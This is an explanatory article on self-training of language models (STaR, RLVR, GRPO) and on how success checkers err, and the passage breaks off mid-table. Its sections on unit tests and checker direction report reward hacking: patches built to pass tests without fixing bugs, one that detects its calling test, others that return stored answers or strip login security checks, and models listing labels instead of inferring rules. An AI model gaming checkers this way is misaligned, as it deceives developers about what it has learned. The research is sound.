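# Self-training and its dependence on a reliable success checker

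## How a model trains on its own successes

Self-training is a family of machine learning methods in which a model learns from its own output. The model attempts a set of tasks, a procedure selects the successful attempts, and further training makes similar attempts more likely. Developers of language models use it mainly for mathematics and programming, where a computer can compare an answer with a known one or run the code to see whether it works. The method is attractive mostly because worked solutions are slow and expensive for people to write, while a model can produce thousands in an afternoon. But a model that still needs the training gets many of its tasks wrong, so the method depends on selecting the successful attempts accurately.

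One round of the loop has four steps:

1. The learner (the model in training) produces one or more attempts at each task. An attempt is a single sampled output, such as a solution or a program. Sampling involves chance, so the same task yields different attempts.
2. A checker accepts or rejects each attempt. The checker is whatever procedure decides, in practice, whether an attempt succeeded, and it can be wrong in either direction.
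3. Training makes the learner more likely to produce attempts like the accepted ones.
4. The updated learner goes back to step 1.

Research papers often call the attempts rollouts and the checker a verifier. Only the second step adds information about what a right answer is, and the other three would run the same way on wrong answers.

### STaR

The standard early example for language models is *STaR*, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) set out to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model that is very small by present standards, to write down its reasoning before it answers. Large collections of questions with answers already existed, but collections that included the reasoning were rare and expensive to commission.

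For CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge with five options per question, the researchers placed ten worked examples with written reasoning before each new question. This technique, called few-shot prompting, leads the model to continue the text in the style of the examples without any training. GPT-J then wrote reasoning and an answer for each of the 9,741 training questions. The researchers kept the attempts whose final answer matched the dataset's answer key and fine-tuned GPT-J on them, meaning they continued its training so that it learned to imitate those texts. They then had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the process until accuracy stopped rising. Training a model to imitate only the attempts that a checker accepted is called filtered fine-tuning.

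Each round of training started over from the original GPT-J to guard against overfitting, so one round influenced the next only through its accepted attempts.

Under this filter, a question the model never answers correctly adds nothing to the training set, and Zelikman and colleagues found that the loop eventually stopped solving new problems. Their fix, which they call rationalization, is to show the model the correct answer and ask for reasoning that leads to it. One example in the prompt asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, with "grocery cart" marked as correct. If the model's reasoning ends in the marked answer, the researchers delete the hint and add the attempt to the training set as though the model had produced it unaided.

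Accuracy rose well above both baselines:

| | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K (school word problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, few-shot prompt with reasoning | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| GPT-J fine-tuned on answers alone | 60.0% | 5.8% |
| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, this put GPT-J about level with a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is some thirty times larger and scored 73.0%. The last row of the GSM8K column is weak evidence about rationalization, because rationalization supplied only 0.5% of the training data there and that run also had ten extra rounds. Rationalization clearly mattered on addition, where accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, the model got 89.5% of sums of one to five digits right, against 76.3% for a model trained on 10,000 sums without written working. Without rationalization,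 the model learned the lengths in order, doing poorly on n-digit sums until it was good at sums of n − 1 digits.

The loop needs some successful attempts to keep, however. It failed to start with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on arithmetic. Zelikman and colleagues conclude from observation, without measuring a threshold, that few-shot performance must be above chance for the first round to work, which means the model must be big enough to have some reasoning ability already. GPT-J began below 1% on two-digit sums, so the base success rate (the share of the learner's attempts that are truly successful before a round of training) can evidently be tiny for part of a task, at least when training also includes rationalization and some easier sums.

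Lucky guesses also cause trouble. A learner that picked at random among five options would match the key on about 1,950 of those 9,741 questions, and the filter would store its reasoning for every one. On yes-or-no questions, it would store about half. The STaR paper lists tasks with a high chance of guessing right as a second limit of the method, because they let in many poor rationales, and it leaves filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem. In one example from its appendix, the model had to say what a small dog is likely to be barking up after a squirrel has run home. It wrote that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that the answer was a tree. Because that answer is correct, the attempt counts as a success.

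In addition problems, wrong working rarely produces the right sum, so checking only the final answer filters out bad reasoning more reliably than it does on some other tasks. When the researchers raised the sampling temperature, a setting that makes outputs more random, more attempts reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. Models trained on those attempts performed worse, and their written working on addition problems drifted into nonsense. The researchers give no figures for this, but it is an early example of how a filter's mistakes affect later rounds of training.

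### From a filter to a reward

Filtered fine-tuning throws failures away. Reinforcement learning can use them. In reinforcement learning each attempt earns a number, the reward, and training shifts probability towards attempts that earn more. *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of openly published language models, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, for the case where an automatic check supplies that number. For an attempt $y$ at a task $x$, the learner trains to maximise

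$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right]$$

Here $v$ is 10 if a fixed program marks the attempt correct and 0 otherwise. The KL term measures how far the learner's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for that change.

The Tulu team used about 30,000 tasks, half of them mathematics and half instructions with a constraint that a program can test. Other training had already made the models strong, and the gains were modest. The 8-billion-parameter version improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a harder set of problems. The 70-billion-parameter version stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little room to improve.

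*Tulu 3* describes RLVR as a simplified form of bootstrapping methods like STaR. In basic reinforcement learning, each attempt's contribution to the update is its reward multiplied by the direction that makes the attempt more likely. Zelikman and colleagues point out that if the reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, failed attempts contribute nothing, so the update is approximately the same as using STaR's filter. Subtracting the average reward from each attempt's reward makes failures count too, because it turns their zeros into negative numbers.

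GRPO, or group relative policy optimization, does the subtracting within a group of attempts at the same task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it. Each attempt $i$ in the group gets a score, its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If a model makes eight attempts at one problem and the checker accepts two, the rewards are two 1s and six 0s. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each accepted attempt scores (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected attempt scores (0 − 0.25)/0.433, or about −0.58, so the eight scores sum to zero. Training raises the probability of every token (word or piece of a word) in the accepted attempts and lowers it for every token in the rejected ones, in proportion to these scores. A cap on how much any one update can gain from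 a changed probability, and a KL penalty like the one above, keep the model from changing abruptly.

The scores depend on how rare success is. If the checker accepted only one of the eight attempts, that attempt would score +2.65. If it accepted seven, each of those seven would score +0.38. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) makes the same point about hard prompts, where the few correct attempts can give a strong training signal. But if all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem that round. If a model succeeded on 1% of its attempts, this would happen in about 92% of its groups.

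This arithmetic is the same whether or not the two accepted attempts were actually correct. *DeepSeekMath* acknowledges that, to some extent, all methods in this family, including filtered fine-tuning, rely fully on the reward signal, and that no one can guarantee the signal is always reliable.

The evidence in *DeepSeekMath* that making failed attempts less likely helps is weaker than it looks. On a model with 1.3 billion parameters, GRPO beat a version of filtered fine-tuning that drew its attempts from the current learner. However, GRPO's rewards came from a second trained model that graded answers on a scale, while the filtered version used plain answer matching, so the methods differed in how they scored answers as well as in how they treated failures. The paper has a cleaner comparison for step 4 of the loop. With the filter held fixed, sampling from the current learner did about as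 well early on as sampling from the original model, and clearly better later. This is expected, since the two models are nearly the same at first.

GRPO also runs without a grading model. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes it in the same form as the worked example, with a reward of 1 when the answer is equivalent to the reference and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made such rewards famous. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), Guo, Yang and colleagues skipped the usual stage of training on worked examples and began with GRPO, using 16 attempts per question. A rule compared final answers in mathematics with the known ones, and code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward, with equal weight, covered formatting. Over 10,400 training steps, accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational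 Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), a researcher named Sun guessed that almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models might owe something to this work.

R1-Zero started without any examples. Its first successes came from pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and answer keys and test suites identified them. Guo and colleagues did not use trained grading models for the reasoning tasks, because in their experience learners find ways to exploit such graders in long runs. "The success of pure RL depends on reliable reward signals," they write. This is a judgement from practice by a team that had just got very good results with a reliable signal.

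### Older loops, and where they got their first signal

Training a model on its own guesses is a much older idea than language models. Since the 1970s, statisticians have used the EM algorithm, which alternates between filling in missing labels with the model's current estimates and refitting the model to them. Yarowsky's 1995 paper *Unsupervised Word Sense Disambiguation Rivaling Supervised Methods* used a similar loop to tell apart the senses of ambiguous words.

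Yarowsky's example is the word "plant". He collected 7,538 uses of it and labelled the 82 that occurred with "life" as living things and the 106 that occurred with "manufacturing" as factories, which left 98% unlabelled. A classifier learned from the 188 labelled cases which neighbouring words go with each sense, then labelled further cases where its estimated probability was high enough. It retrained on the larger set and repeated the process until the set stopped changing. Across twelve words, this method averaged 95.5% accuracy with the best starting labels, compared with 96.1% for the same kind of classifier trained on hand-labelled examples.

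The trusted signal here is the seed words, which came from a dictionary or from a person who spent a couple of minutes listing them. After that, the only check on a new label was the classifier's own confidence. Yarowsky saw an advantage in putting the outside information "at the beginning, where it can be most useful as an anchor and guide." But his results depended on the quality of the seeds. For "sake" (a benefit, or the Japanese drink), seeds from dictionary definitions gave 95.8% accuracy, while one seed word per sense gave 59.6%. That is worse than always choosing the more common sense, which would have given 82.8% without any learning.

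"Sake" was the outlier, and accuracy with single seed words averaged 90.6% across the twelve words. The loop could also remove a label when later examples undermined it, and Yarowsky reports that this typically corrected early mistakes. It helped that most uses of a word carry several clues to its sense. But he warned that some strong, misleading clues may become entrenched, and he added random disturbances to the process to dislodge them.

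STaR was inspired by another earlier method, expert iteration. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges. A slow search evaluates a position by playing out thousands of simulated games from it, with random moves once a game leaves the part of the tree already explored. A neural network learns to imitate the moves the search chooses. The network then guides the next search, which plays better, and the network learns to imitate that search too. The search won 97% of games against its unguided version when a trained network guided it, but only 56% when it ran twice as many simulations instead. The final program learned without human games and beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program.

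The first reliable signal in Hex is the win condition. A few lines of code can check whether a chain of black stones joins the two edges. A single win is weak evidence that any one move was good, much as a right answer on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of good reasoning, but the search averages over 10,000 games before choosing a move. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, follows the same plan, with the rules of the game determining who won. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) describes how tree search improves on the network's moves, while the network plays against itself and trains to predict the search's play and the value of positions.

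A self-training loop is easy to start in games. Hex, for example, cannot end in a draw, so even two players who move at random produce a winner every time, and the rules identify that winner without error. By contrast, a language model that gets every sum wrong produces no correct answers to train on, however good the checker is.

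## What a success checker is and how it can be wrong

In Hex, a designer can safely leave the judging to the rules. Most tasks are less tidy, and it helps to keep three things apart:

- The aim is what the designer wants the learner to become able to do.
- The success predicate is the yes-or-no condition that defines what should count as success on a task.
- The checker is the procedure that applies this condition to each attempt.

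For a geometry problem, the aim might be sound geometrical reasoning. The predicate might be that the final answer equals the known angle, and the checker might be a program that finds the final answer in the model's text and compares it with a stored one. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of such a program misapplying its predicate. In one, the stored answer was π/4 and the model wrote 45°, which is the same angle, but the program marked it wrong. In another, the stored answer for the number of points where a polygon's diagonals cross was "n choose 4", and the program rejected the equivalent expression n(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)/24.

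The dog and squirrel example from STaR's appendix shows a different kind of problem. The model's answer, a tree, matched the key, so the checker applied the predicate correctly, but the predicate didn't cover the reasoning. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in RLVR checkers, that taking a correct final answer as the target is already a choice. If the predicate also required valid reasoning, accepting the squirrel answer would be a checker error. An error rate is therefore meaningful only relative to a predicate, and two people using different predicates can correctly measure different rates for the same checker.

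Wrong programs that pass their tests are easier to classify. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python tasks with tests. One task asks for a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, which in Python does not preserve order, but it still passed all the original tests. The natural predicate is that the function returns the right output for every valid input. A handful of tests can't establish that, so the fault lies with the checker. If success were defined as passing the tests, the fault would lie with the predicate instead, and the program would still be wrong.

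Training can also fail in its aim when the predicate and the checker are both fine. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training groups of AI agents, lists several training environments that leaked their own answers. In SWE-Gym, a set of software repair tasks, the version history still contained the real fix. A learner that copies this fix submits a correct program that would pass any correct test, but it has learned to search old commits rather than to repair software. During one training run, the developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories, many for problems that their earlier audits had missed.

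### Reward models, step scores and benchmarks

Other tools also evaluate outputs. Developers train a preference reward model on people's choices between pairs of outputs, so that it gives higher scores to the kind people pick. The score isn't based on a success predicate, so a high score means that people would probably like the output, which may still be false. A language model can either score outputs by preference or check them for success. If its prompt states a predicate and asks for a yes or a no, it is working as a checker, and papers usually call it a judge.

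A process reward scores each step of the reasoning instead of only the outcome. It might have caught the squirrel. But to train it, someone has to label individual steps as sound or unsound, which is hard to do well. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate from *DeepSeekMath* that about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of these labels, are wrong.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a checker attached, used to compare models rather than train them. Errors in the checker can change the ranking. On HumanEval's original tests, ChatGPT and the open model WizardCoder-CodeLlama both scored 73.2%, and another open model, Phind-CodeLlama, scored 71.3%. When Liu and colleagues used a much larger set of tests, ChatGPT scored 63.4%, behind WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 64.6% and Phind-CodeLlama at 67.1%. A wrong verdict in a benchmark misleads people who read the ranking, whereas in a training loop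 it leads the model to imitate a wrong program. Some test suites are used for both purposes. MBPP, a set of 974 Python problems with three tests each, began as a benchmark, and *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) describes an experiment that used its tests as the reward for GRPO.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a learner makes 100 attempts, of which 20 truly succeed, and a checker judges them all:

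| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Truly failed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 26 | 74 | 100 |

The standard measures all come from these counts:

- The true-positive rate is the share of successful attempts that the checker accepts: 18/20, or 90%. Many papers call it recall.
- The false-negative rate is the share of successful attempts that the checker rejects: 2/20, or 10%.
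- The false-positive rate is the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts: 8/80, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of accepted attempts that are truly successful: 18/26, or about 69%.
- Youden's index, or J, is the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate: 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

Precision looks poor here because failures outnumber successes four to one, even though the checker is right nine times out of ten on successes and failures alike. If 80 of 100 attempts succeeded, the same checker would accept 72 of the successes and 2 of the failures. Its precision would then be 97%, while J would still be 0.8.

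This effect is large enough to mislead a careless reader. Huang and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model as a judge of mathematical answers. The judge's precision averaged 0.79 on the answers that a rule-based checker had not accepted, which were mostly wrong. Its precision was between 0.97 and 0.99 when the answers that the checker had accepted were also included.

J has a direct meaning when the checker's verdict is the reward. Write $r^*$ for the true result (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $\tilde r$ for the reward the checker gives. Then

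$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r \mid r^*] = \mathrm{FPR} + J\,r^*$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. In the example, a successful attempt earns 0.9 on average and a failed one earns 0.1, and J is the gap between them. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which cancels the constant term and leaves a signal in proportion to J. Gupta and Joshi add that this scaling is exact only for the subtraction, because dividing by the standard deviation brings in a further factor. A checker that accepts everything has a J of zero despite its perfect true-positive rate. One that tosses a coin also has a J of zero, because it accepts half of the successes and half of the failures.

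### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

The formula assumes that the checker is equally likely to accept any failed attempt. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this assumption explicit in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They treat the checker as a noisy channel that flips the true result with one fixed probability for successes and another for failures, regardless of the question or answer. They concede that real errors can depend on content, in which case the two rates are only averages.

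A checker's error is random if its probability depends only on whether the attempt truly succeeded. It is systematic if its probability also depends on some other property of the attempt, such as its format or a keyword. Gupta and Joshi take this distinction from Egashira and colleagues. Rejecting 45° because the answer key lists π/4 is a systematic false negative. Unit tests also err systematically, since a wrong program that passes them once will normally pass them every time.

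An exploitable error is a systematic false positive with a trigger that the learner can discover and reproduce. Gupta and Joshi add that the learner must be able to produce the trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The table of 100 attempts can't reveal such an error, because the error rates and J would be the same whether its eight false positives were random or shared a trigger. If they were random, the learner couldn't get more of them by changing its behaviour. But if all eight consisted of a single opening brace, which one fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' experiments did accept as an answer, the learner could in principle raise its acceptance rate to 100% by writing nothing else.

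Some systematic false positives are not worth exploiting. Gupta and Joshi describe an answer checker that accepts any number within one of the reference answer, provided the reference is at least 10,000. A learner would already have to come within one of the right answer to exploit this.

### Answer-matching rules

*Checking the Checkers* is the broadest collection of measured error rates so far. Its two authors, both independent researchers, used keyword searches and the reference lists of four earlier papers to find work published up to September 2026. They kept 58 studies and recorded which checker each one used, the direction of its errors and what happened in training. Because the studies use different models and different standards for what counts as correct, the survey compares the direction of errors but does not pool their sizes. Of the 46 studies that train a model, 44 use one from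 the Qwen family, and most of the tasks are mathematical. Almost all the error rates were measured on fixed collections of outputs rather than on a model during training.

The survey's clearest pattern is that rules for matching answers mostly fail by rejecting correct work. Huang and colleagues supply much of the evidence. They took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematical training sets, collected answers from several models, and had GPT-4o label each answer as right or wrong. Two human annotators checked 1,000 of the labels, including some from a general-science set, and agreed with GPT-4o closely (a Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers then ran three widely used rule-based checkers on the answers of the strongest model. One of them, Verl's, mainly compares strings. The other two can parse mathematical notation. These are their true-positive rates:

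| Checker | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

Precision was between 98% and 100% in every case. The paper's headline figure, that rules miss 14% of correct answers, is Verl's average over the four mathematical sets. The other two checkers missed 7% or 8%. All three did badly on general science, where the best of them rejected four in ten correct answers. The rules also missed more correct answers from strong reasoning models than from weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to hard problems that only the strong models solve and whose answers take forms the rules do not cover.

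Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, studied the same problem by examining answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. They had a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of some 250,000 mathematical problems four times, and collected about 226,000 properly formatted answers that the checker had rejected. Two language models then re-examined these answers, and both judged 87,000 of them (38.5%) to be correct. The researchers read 200 of those 87,000 and disagreed with the models on one. Most of the checker's mistakes involved ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting, and then by differences in notation such as an interval in place of an inequality.

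The 38.5% figure is the share of *rejected* answers that were correct, though the abstract of *TinyV* invites misreading by referring to 38% of all the model's responses. In the table of 100 attempts, the same quantity is 2/74, or under 3%, while the false-negative rate is 10%. We can also estimate a rough lower limit on the false-negative rate in this audit. The model gave about a million answers. Even if the checker accepted all 774,000 or so answers outside the rejected group and every one was correct, the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers would be about 10% of all correct answers. The real rate is presumably higher, and this lower limit is reasonably consistent with Huang and colleagues' results.

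TinyV is a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that rechecks answers the rules reject. It skips answers the rules accept, which keeps the overhead to about 6%. Using TinyV in GRPO training raised the final average score across four mathematical benchmarks by 2.6 to 2.8 points. Huang and colleagues built a checker that works the same way and found that it recovered about 3 points of true-positive rate. Because this kind of checker can only turn rejections into acceptances, it may add false positives while it removes false negatives. Gupta and Joshi note that the TinyV paper does not report how often its model accepts wrong answers that the rules had rejected.

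Some checker errors come only from how the checker is configured. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit by Xin that tested four set-ups of common mathematical checkers on the same rewritten answers, all equivalent to the reference. The set-ups accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them. Two set-ups of the same software library disagreed on half the cases.

### Unit tests

Human-written tests tend to err in the other direction, by passing incorrect programs. HumanEval has fewer than ten tests per task on average. Liu and colleagues raised that average to about 764 with a tool called EvalPlus. ChatGPT wrote around 30 inputs for each task, and a program altered them to make a thousand more. EvalPlus then ran each model's solution on these inputs and compared its output with that of a reference solution. The scores of almost all 26 models fell, with GPT-4 dropping from 88.4% to 76.2%.

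These percentages are shares of 164 tasks, with one program per task, so they convert into counts. If the extended tests are right, the original tests performed like this:

| Model | Passed original tests | Passed extended tests | Precision of original tests | False-positive rate of original tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 145 | 125 | 86% | 51% (20 of 39) |
| ChatGPT | 120 | 104 | 87% | 27% (16 of 60) |
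| CodeGen-16B | 54 | 44 | 81% | 8% (10 of 120) |

Half of GPT-4's wrong programs passed the same tests, but only a twelfth of CodeGen's did. This is likely because a weak model's wrong programs mostly fail in obvious ways, while GPT-4's tend to fail on the corner cases that the original tests left out. A checker's false-positive rate therefore depends on the model being checked, and a rate measured on one model may be a poor guide to the rate on another.

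The extended tests are also imperfect. Gupta and Joshi report that the original MBPP tests accept 15.3% of the samples that an extended set rejects, but inspection showed that only about half of those accepted programs are wrong. Reference solutions can also contain errors. Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions, including a date checker that rejects 31 December 1999 because it is missing a pair of brackets, an error that none of the original tests had exposed.

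Tests for larger software tasks can be lenient in the same way. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source projects, each with the project's own fix and tests. Rajan asked a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then ran each passing patch beside the real fix to see whether they behaved differently. The model succeeded on 11 of 49 tasks (22.4%), and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 57.8% on average. One patch checked whether it was being called from either of two particular test functions and changed its behavior only then.

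These figures are the shares of tasks on which a deliberate attacker can fool the checker, not false-positive rates for ordinary attempts. Rajan's second experiment is closer to what happens in self-training. He took 873 patches from the data behind an openly released coding agent. The developers had kept them all because they passed the tests, but each differed from the reference fix. When he ran them, 19.4% gave a different result on a case that the bug report describes. A language model then reviewed those cases and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes and most of the remaining differences to be harmless. Two reviews by different models together support a range from 6.4% to 10.5%. No person labelled any of the patches, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the individual cases are convincing. One accepted patch detected the tests' random seeds and returned stored answers, and another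 removed security checks from a login service.

### Language-model judges

Judges mostly err by accepting too much. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Cai and colleagues measured a rule-based checker and a language-model judge on the same task. Gupta and Joshi quote their rates together with several others, and J follows by subtraction:

| Checker and task | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J |
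|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-matching rule, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, mathematics | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

A rubric here is a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. AceMath-7B-RM, the trained reward model in the last row, is an exception. It rejected nearly two in five correct responses and accepted hardly any wrong ones. However, the wrong responses in that test were made by corrupting right ones, and may have been easier to spot than a learner's natural mistakes. Huang and colleagues found another exception in a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, which missed 22% to 28% of correct mathematical answers. They suspect that small models overthink simple comparisons.

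When most answers are correct, a judge can have high precision and still accept a sizable share of the wrong ones. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge has a true-positive rate of 95% and a precision of 98%. It accepts about 86 correct answers and nearly 2 wrong ones. Since only 10 answers are wrong, its false-positive rate is about 17%.

Judging answers without a reference answer is harder, and it gets harder as the learner improves. Gupta and Joshi report a case where the share of wrong answers such a judge caught fell from 68% to 17% as the model producing them grew stronger. Adding judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In a study by Kohli, the votes of nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes.

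### What decides the direction of error

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a checker produces false negatives or false positives depends on what it checks and who built it, and that the broad type of checker is only a rough guide. What it checks matters because a matching rule accepts only the forms of a right answer that its author thought of, so it produces false negatives when a right answer takes another form. False positives occur when a test suite accepts a program with a fault that its author didn't think to test for.

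Rule-based checkers accept wrong work when they test a stand-in for the real goal. The survey describes a logic benchmark in which the learner should infer a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels the learner assigns to them. Models trained with this checker's verdict as the reward sometimes listed the labels one by one without inferring a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Similarly, a formal proof checker can confirm a proof of a statement that doesn't capture the intended problem.

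The main evidence for the builder's influence is Rajan's attempt to repair weak test suites with tests written by a language model. Of those new tests, 61.9% failed on the project's own correct fix, so they would have replaced false positives with false negatives. Rajan also cites the SWEPatchTest study, in which only 9.21% of model-written test suites both accepted correct patches and rejected incorrect ones.

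Human-written tests can also be too strict. An OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. The share across the whole benchmark is probably much lower, because tests that reject correct solutions make a task look hard. Rajan found tests in the same benchmark that accept wrong patches, so a single set of human-written tests can contain many errors of both kinds.

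## Why training on one's own output needs a checker

A checker's errors matter in training because the learner imitates whatever the checker accepts. The argument for a reliable checker has three premises:

1. Selection gives the loop its direction. Without it, nothing in the loop favours right answers over wrong ones.
2. A weak learner cannot select reliably for itself on tasks that it mostly fails.
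3. The attempts that the checker accepts early shape what the learner produces later.

Together, these three premises imply that a self-training loop most needs a trustworthy checker at the start, when the learner is least able to check its own output. Without the premise that selection determines the direction of training, the other two would hardly matter.

Without a checker, the learner trains on all its attempts, so its training set is a random sample of what it already writes. If 30% of its attempts succeed, about 30% of the training set is correct, and a learner that imitates the set perfectly will still succeed about 30% of the time. In practice it may do worse, because outputs that happen to be missing from the sample become even rarer in the next round.

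Model collapse is the deterioration that can follow when models train on generated data. *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) treats selecting among that data as the remedy. As a short calculation shows, verification helps only if the checker can tell right from wrong and the learner has produced something right, so the paper's slogan, "verification is all you need!", is too strong.

### How much filtering gains

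Let $p$ be the base success rate, and let TPR and FPR be the checker's true-positive and false-positive rates. The checker accepts a share $a$ of all attempts:

$$a = p\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-p)\,\mathrm{FPR}$$

The successful share of the accepted attempts, which is the checker's precision, is $p\,\mathrm{TPR}/a$. Subtracting $p$ gives the gain over the unfiltered attempts:

$$\frac{p\,\mathrm{TPR}}{a} - p = \frac{p\,(\mathrm{TPR}-a)}{a} = \frac{p(1-p)\,J}{a}$$

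The last step holds because $\mathrm{TPR} - a$ equals $(1-p)J$, where $J$ is Youden's index.

Suppose a learner succeeds on 30% of its attempts, and the checker accepts 90% of successes and 20% of failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, the checker accepts 270 of the 300 successes and 140 of the 700 failures, so about 66% of the 410 retained attempts are successes. The formula gives the same result, since 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 / 0.41 is about 0.36, and adding 0.30 gives 0.66.

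If $J$ is zero, the gain is zero. Using a coin toss as the checker would discard half the attempts and leave a set that is still 30% successful. If $J$ is negative, filtering lowers the success rate. A checker with the two rates swapped, accepting 20% of successes and 90% of failures, would leave a set that is only 9% successful. The factor $p(1-p)$ also makes the gain zero when the learner always fails or always succeeds, however good the checker is.

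The 66% figure can overstate the gain from training if tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose the learner succeeds 60% of the time on half the tasks and never on the rest. Its overall success rate is still 30%, and 66% of the attempts accepted by the same checker are still correct. But part of that increase comes from easy tasks making up a larger share of the accepted attempts. On the easy tasks, 87% of accepted attempts are correct, and on the hard ones none are, so a learner that reproduced the accepted attempts on each task would average about 44%. To predict the effect of training, we have to calculate the gain for each task and then take the average.

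### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured this per-task gain in real language models that acted as their own checkers. They call it the generation-verification gap: the improvement from reweighting a model's outputs with a verification score, before any training. Let $f$ be the model that produces the attempts, $g$ the model that scores them, and $S$ the average success rate. Then

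$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = S(f[w_g]) - S(f), \qquad f[w_g](y \mid x) \propto f(y \mid x)\,w_g(x,y)$$

where $w_g(x,y)$ is the weight that the score gives to attempt $y$ at task $x$. If the weight is 1 for accepted attempts and 0 for rejected ones, reweighting is the same as filtering.

Measuring the gap before training excludes improvements unrelated to selection. When Song and colleagues trained models on their own filtered answers, two models gained more accuracy in the first round than the filtering could explain. The researchers traced the extra gain to formatting, as the models had learned to put their answers where the scoring program checked for them.

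For the main measurements, each model wrote 128 answers to every question and scored each answer once. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the high-scoring answers with the accuracy of all 128. They used pre-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and several scoring methods. One method used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct", and another asked the model for written reasons and a score from 1 to 10.

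Bigger models did not have bigger gaps in absolute terms. With the probability method, the gaps for four Qwen-2 models, from smallest to largest, were 3.4, 5.3, 4.7 and 2.4 points. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so the researchers also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the example with a 30% success rate, the relative gap is 36 points out of a possible 70, or about 0.5. When models gave written scores, the relative gap grew roughly with the logarithm of pre-training computation, so each tenfold increase in computation would add about the same amount, though the rate differed between model families.

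Song and colleagues conclude that small models cannot improve themselves. The gaps for Qwen-1.5 0.5B, Qwen-2 0.5B and Llama-2 7B were zero or negative with nearly every scoring method, even though the models got some answers right. This is direct evidence that a weak learner checks its own work poorly. It doesn't fully support their conclusion, though, because Qwen-2 0.5B had the 3.4-point gap mentioned above.

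The researchers also had one model score another's answers. The gap was larger when the scorer was stronger and smaller when the answerer was stronger, presumably because a stronger answerer's mistakes are harder to spot.

The size of the gap also depends on the task. These are results for three Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, and on small 4-by-4 sudoku puzzles:

| Model | Natural Questions: accuracy | Gap (points) | Sudoku: accuracy | Gap (points) |
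|---|---|---|---|---|
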